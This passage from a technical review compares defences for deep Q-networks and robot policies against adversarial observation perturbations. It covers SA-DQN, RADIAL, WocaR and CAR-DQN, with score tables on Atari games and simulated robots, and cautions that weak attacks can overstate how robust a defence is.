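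SA-DQN and RADIAL handle each frame separately, while *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* uses the worst-case critic described earlier to account for the rest of the episode during training. Its WocaR-DQN trains three Q-networks together: one learns normal values, one learns worst-case values, and the third combines the two and chooses the actions. The weight on the worst case rises slowly during training.

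CAR-DQN, from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), changes the Q-learning loss itself. For a recorded step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, it minimises

max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} | r + γ·max_{a′} Q_target(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |,

where Q_target is the estimate of the target network. The inner attacker moves one Q-value as far as possible from where it should be, in either direction, so this is a relative of the largest-deviation objective. CAR-DQN also gives more weight to the steps in each training batch with the largest errors.

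This rests on a theorem that the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy under attack, provided that no permitted change turns a state into one where a different action is best. That condition is plausible for changes of one grey level. When it holds, an agent with perfect Q-values would choose correctly even from the altered frame. On this view, an ordinary Q-network is fragile because its estimates are accurate on average but badly wrong on some inputs that were not in its training data.

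The paper tested this by training networks to minimise the average error, the squared error or the largest error. In RoadRunner, the first two networks scored 43,795 and 30,620 without an attack, and both scored 0 under a one-level attack. The network trained to minimise the largest error scored 49,500 without an attack and 48,230 under the same attack. The paper concludes that minimising the largest error is necessary for robustness.

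But the two versions differ in more than their emphasis on large errors, because only the largest-error version includes a search over altered frames. Another test in the paper kept that search but weighted all steps in a batch equally. That network scored 40,890 in RoadRunner without an attack and 36,760 with one, and its Pong score did not fall under attack. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from training on altered frames, with the emphasis on large errors adding to it in RoadRunner, the harder game.

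CAR-DQN resists one-level attacks even though it still learns by predicting values and nothing in its loss directly widens the greedy action's lead. Value prediction therefore does not in itself make a Q-network fragile.

### Scores under best-action attacks

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports tests of all four defences on Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. The table shows results for RoadRunner, the hardest of the four games, under ten steps of projected gradient descent on the best-action objective. The robust networks were trained to withstand changes of one grey level. "Certified" is the share of frames in which bounds prove that no one-level change can alter the greedy action.

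| Network | Inner step in training | No attack | 1 level | 3 levels | 5 levels | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN | gradient search | 33,380 | 20,482 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| CAR-DQN | gradient search | 49,700 | 43,286 | 25,740 | 2,574 | 0% |
| SA-DQN | bounds | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 | 82% |
| RADIAL-DQN | bounds | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 | 99% |
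| WocaR-DQN | bounds | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 | 96% |
| CAR-DQN | bounds | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 76% |

Changing the input by one grey level reduces the ordinary network's score to zero, while all the networks trained with bounds keep nearly their full score. The same holds in the other three games. For SA-DQN and CAR-DQN, training with bounds gave better protection than training with a gradient search at every budget in the table. This would be expected if the search misses harmful inputs during training.

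The higher scores without an attack are weaker evidence because each robust network started from the ordinary network, which had trained for 6 million steps, and then trained for 4.5 million more. Some of CAR-DQN's improvement from 41,492 to 49,398 may come from the extra training.

A certificate holds whatever objective the attacker uses, but a certification rate of zero does not show that a network is fragile. CAR-DQN with a gradient search kept 43,286 points with no certified frames, either because the bounds are too loose for that network or because a stronger attack would have succeeded. Rates from different papers may not be comparable. For SA-DQN in RoadRunner at one level, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* cites a rate of just over 47%, compared with the 82% here.

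The evaluation also included a second best-action attack, by Huang and colleagues. Both attacks lower the probability of the same action, but they could give very different results. In Pong at five levels, RADIAL-DQN kept a perfect 21 under projected gradient descent but fell to 4.9 under the second attack. CAR-DQN trained with a gradient search did worse under projected gradient descent, scoring −21 compared with −0.8 under the second attack. A good score against one search is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even to other attacks with the same objective.

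### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports attacks on trained SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN networks using the full range of objectives. All the attacks except random noise used 30 steps of projected gradient descent, so the comparison is fairer than the one on ordinary networks. The scores are averages over 50 episodes.

| Attack | SA-DQN, RoadRunner, 1 level | RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner, 3 levels | RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist, 3 levels |
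|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46,440 | 39,102 | 1,060 |
| Random noise | 45,032 | 23,766 | 1,011 |
| Best action | 40,422 | 9,808 | 801 |
| Best action, momentum | 43,856 | 35,598 | 460 |
| Lowest value | 42,790 | 39,866 | 842 |
| Largest deviation | 45,946 | 18,994 | 1,023 |
| Director–actor | 38,652 | 1,366 | 397 |

In the middle column, the director–actor attack leaves RADIAL-DQN with 3% of its normal score using changes of three grey levels. Someone who tested the network only with the lowest-value attack would conclude that changes of this size do no harm. Random noise does more damage than two of the gradient attacks. A gradient attack that does less damage than noise has failed, and its result cannot be used to judge the strength of the defence.

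The lowest-value attack was the strongest one-step attack on the ordinary RoadRunner network and the weakest on this one. That fits the idea that it fails when the worst action is out of reach, since robust training makes every action harder to trigger. The two networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't conclusive. (The BankHeist figure for this attack may be a copying error. The same average and standard deviation appear in the paper for a RADIAL network trained with A3C, which has no Q-values to attack.)

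An attack's strength can depend heavily on how it searches for the input change. Adding momentum to the search made the best-action attack much stronger in BankHeist but nearly useless in RoadRunner. A tester can avoid depending on any one attack by running several and reporting the lowest score.

The objective hardly matters for SA-DQN in BankHeist. At one grey level, it scored between 1,233 and 1,237 points under all six attacks, compared with 1,237 without an attack. Bounds certify over 98% of its frames, so an attacker can change the action in very few of them, whatever the objective.

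These scores are inconsistent with those in the earlier table. Under a best-action attack of three levels in RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN scores 9,808 here and 42,162 there. Both evaluations used networks released by RADIAL's developers, but the scores without an attack also differ (39,102 here and 46,224 there), so the networks or the game settings probably differed. The score of 1,366 under the director–actor attack is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 42,162.

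The robust networks SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN take a single frame as input instead of the four an ordinary Atari agent takes, so an attacker has a quarter as many numbers to change. The SA-DQN setup also cuts the number of actions to six, or four in Pong. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* points out that both simplifications make robust training easier.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* also reports average rewards for Ant, a simulated robot trained with PPO. The table shows what happens to these rewards when training and testing use the same objective.

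| Trained against | No attack | Largest deviation | End-to-end attacker | Director–actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Largest deviation | 4,292 | 4,662 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| End-to-end attacker | 5,359 | 5,240 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Director–actor | 5,469 | 5,328 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The robot trained with a penalty on large deviations appears fully robust to the largest-deviation attack, but its reward is still negative under the director–actor attack. Training against the end-to-end attacker protects against that attacker but only slightly against the director–actor one. A best-action attack alone is likewise a weak test of SA-DQN, because SA-DQN's penalty contains that attack's objective.

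### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still reviews the three older penalties, those of SA, RADIAL and WocaR, as the main state-of-the-art methods of their kind. The attacks researchers use to test defences have improved more for robots than for Q-networks.

In the 2025 evaluation of CAR-DQN, the Q-networks faced only the two best-action attacks, while the PPO robots faced six attacks, including Robust Sarsa and both learned attackers. The robot results show that testing with fewer attacks can miss a weakness. A Walker2d robot trained with WocaR scored 4,373 under the largest-deviation attack, slightly above its normal 4,226, but 1,064 under the director–actor attack. CAR-DQN's high Atari scores therefore show resistance to best-action attacks. For input changes of one grey level, its certificates extend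 this to other objectives on most frames. For changes of three and five levels, these tests don't show whether it resists a planning attacker.

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, tested a deep Q-network that drives a simulated car. Their defence leaves the network unchanged and gives it the average of three filtered versions of each 25-number observation. One version adds random noise, one is reconstructed by an autoencoder, and one is projected onto the main directions in which normal observations vary. In the motorway scenario, a fast gradient sign attack reduced the average reward from 30.63 to 5.87, and the defence raised it to 18.38. The collision rate rose from 0.03 to 0.50 under attack and fell to 0.09 with the defence.

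The attacker in this test computed the gradient for the network without the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters would include them in the calculation. For example, the projection removes any part of the change outside the directions it keeps, so an informed attacker would put the whole change inside them. The attack also took only one step and didn't plan ahead. The reward of 18.38 is therefore an upper limit on what the agent would earn against the strongest attacker with the same budget, and the actual reward could be far lower. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* cites work on image classification in which stronger attacks broke 13 recently published defences.

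The 2025 tests by Sun and colleagues, described in the previous section, are more demanding because they expose defended Q-networks to the director–actor attack and to input changes outside the norm limit.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual way to train an agent against a planning attacker is to alternate between training the two, and that this had been shown only for algorithms such as PPO and A2C, which learn from their current play. This is an obstacle for Q-learning, which also reuses old experience, recorded when both the agent and the attacker behaved differently. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training a separate attacker by deriving it from the agent's own value estimates, but they developed this for soft actor-critic, a method for continuous actions. WocaR-DQN applies a similar idea to Q-networks,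 using bounds in place of a trained attacker.

Even with stronger attacks, the ranking of two defences can depend on whether they are scored by the percentage of reward lost or by the reward still earned. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran the same six attacks on robots trained directly against the strongest attacker. Their Ant robot earned 1,709 without an attack and 1,648 under the worst of the six, a loss of less than 4%. In the 2025 evaluation of CAR-DQN and its PPO counterpart, the reward of an Ant robot trained with the SA penalty fell by more than half, from 5,367 to 2,355. The first robot is far more robust by percentage lost, but the second earns more under attack than the first does without one.

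The same can happen with Q-networks. In the CAR-DQN tests, the Freeway player trained on squared error scored 21.8 without an attack and 21.7 with one, even though the same kind of training gave no protection in the other three games. A player that always walks forward and ignores the traffic would show this pattern. An ordinary Freeway player scores 33.9, so the scores with and without an attack need to be reported together to mean much.
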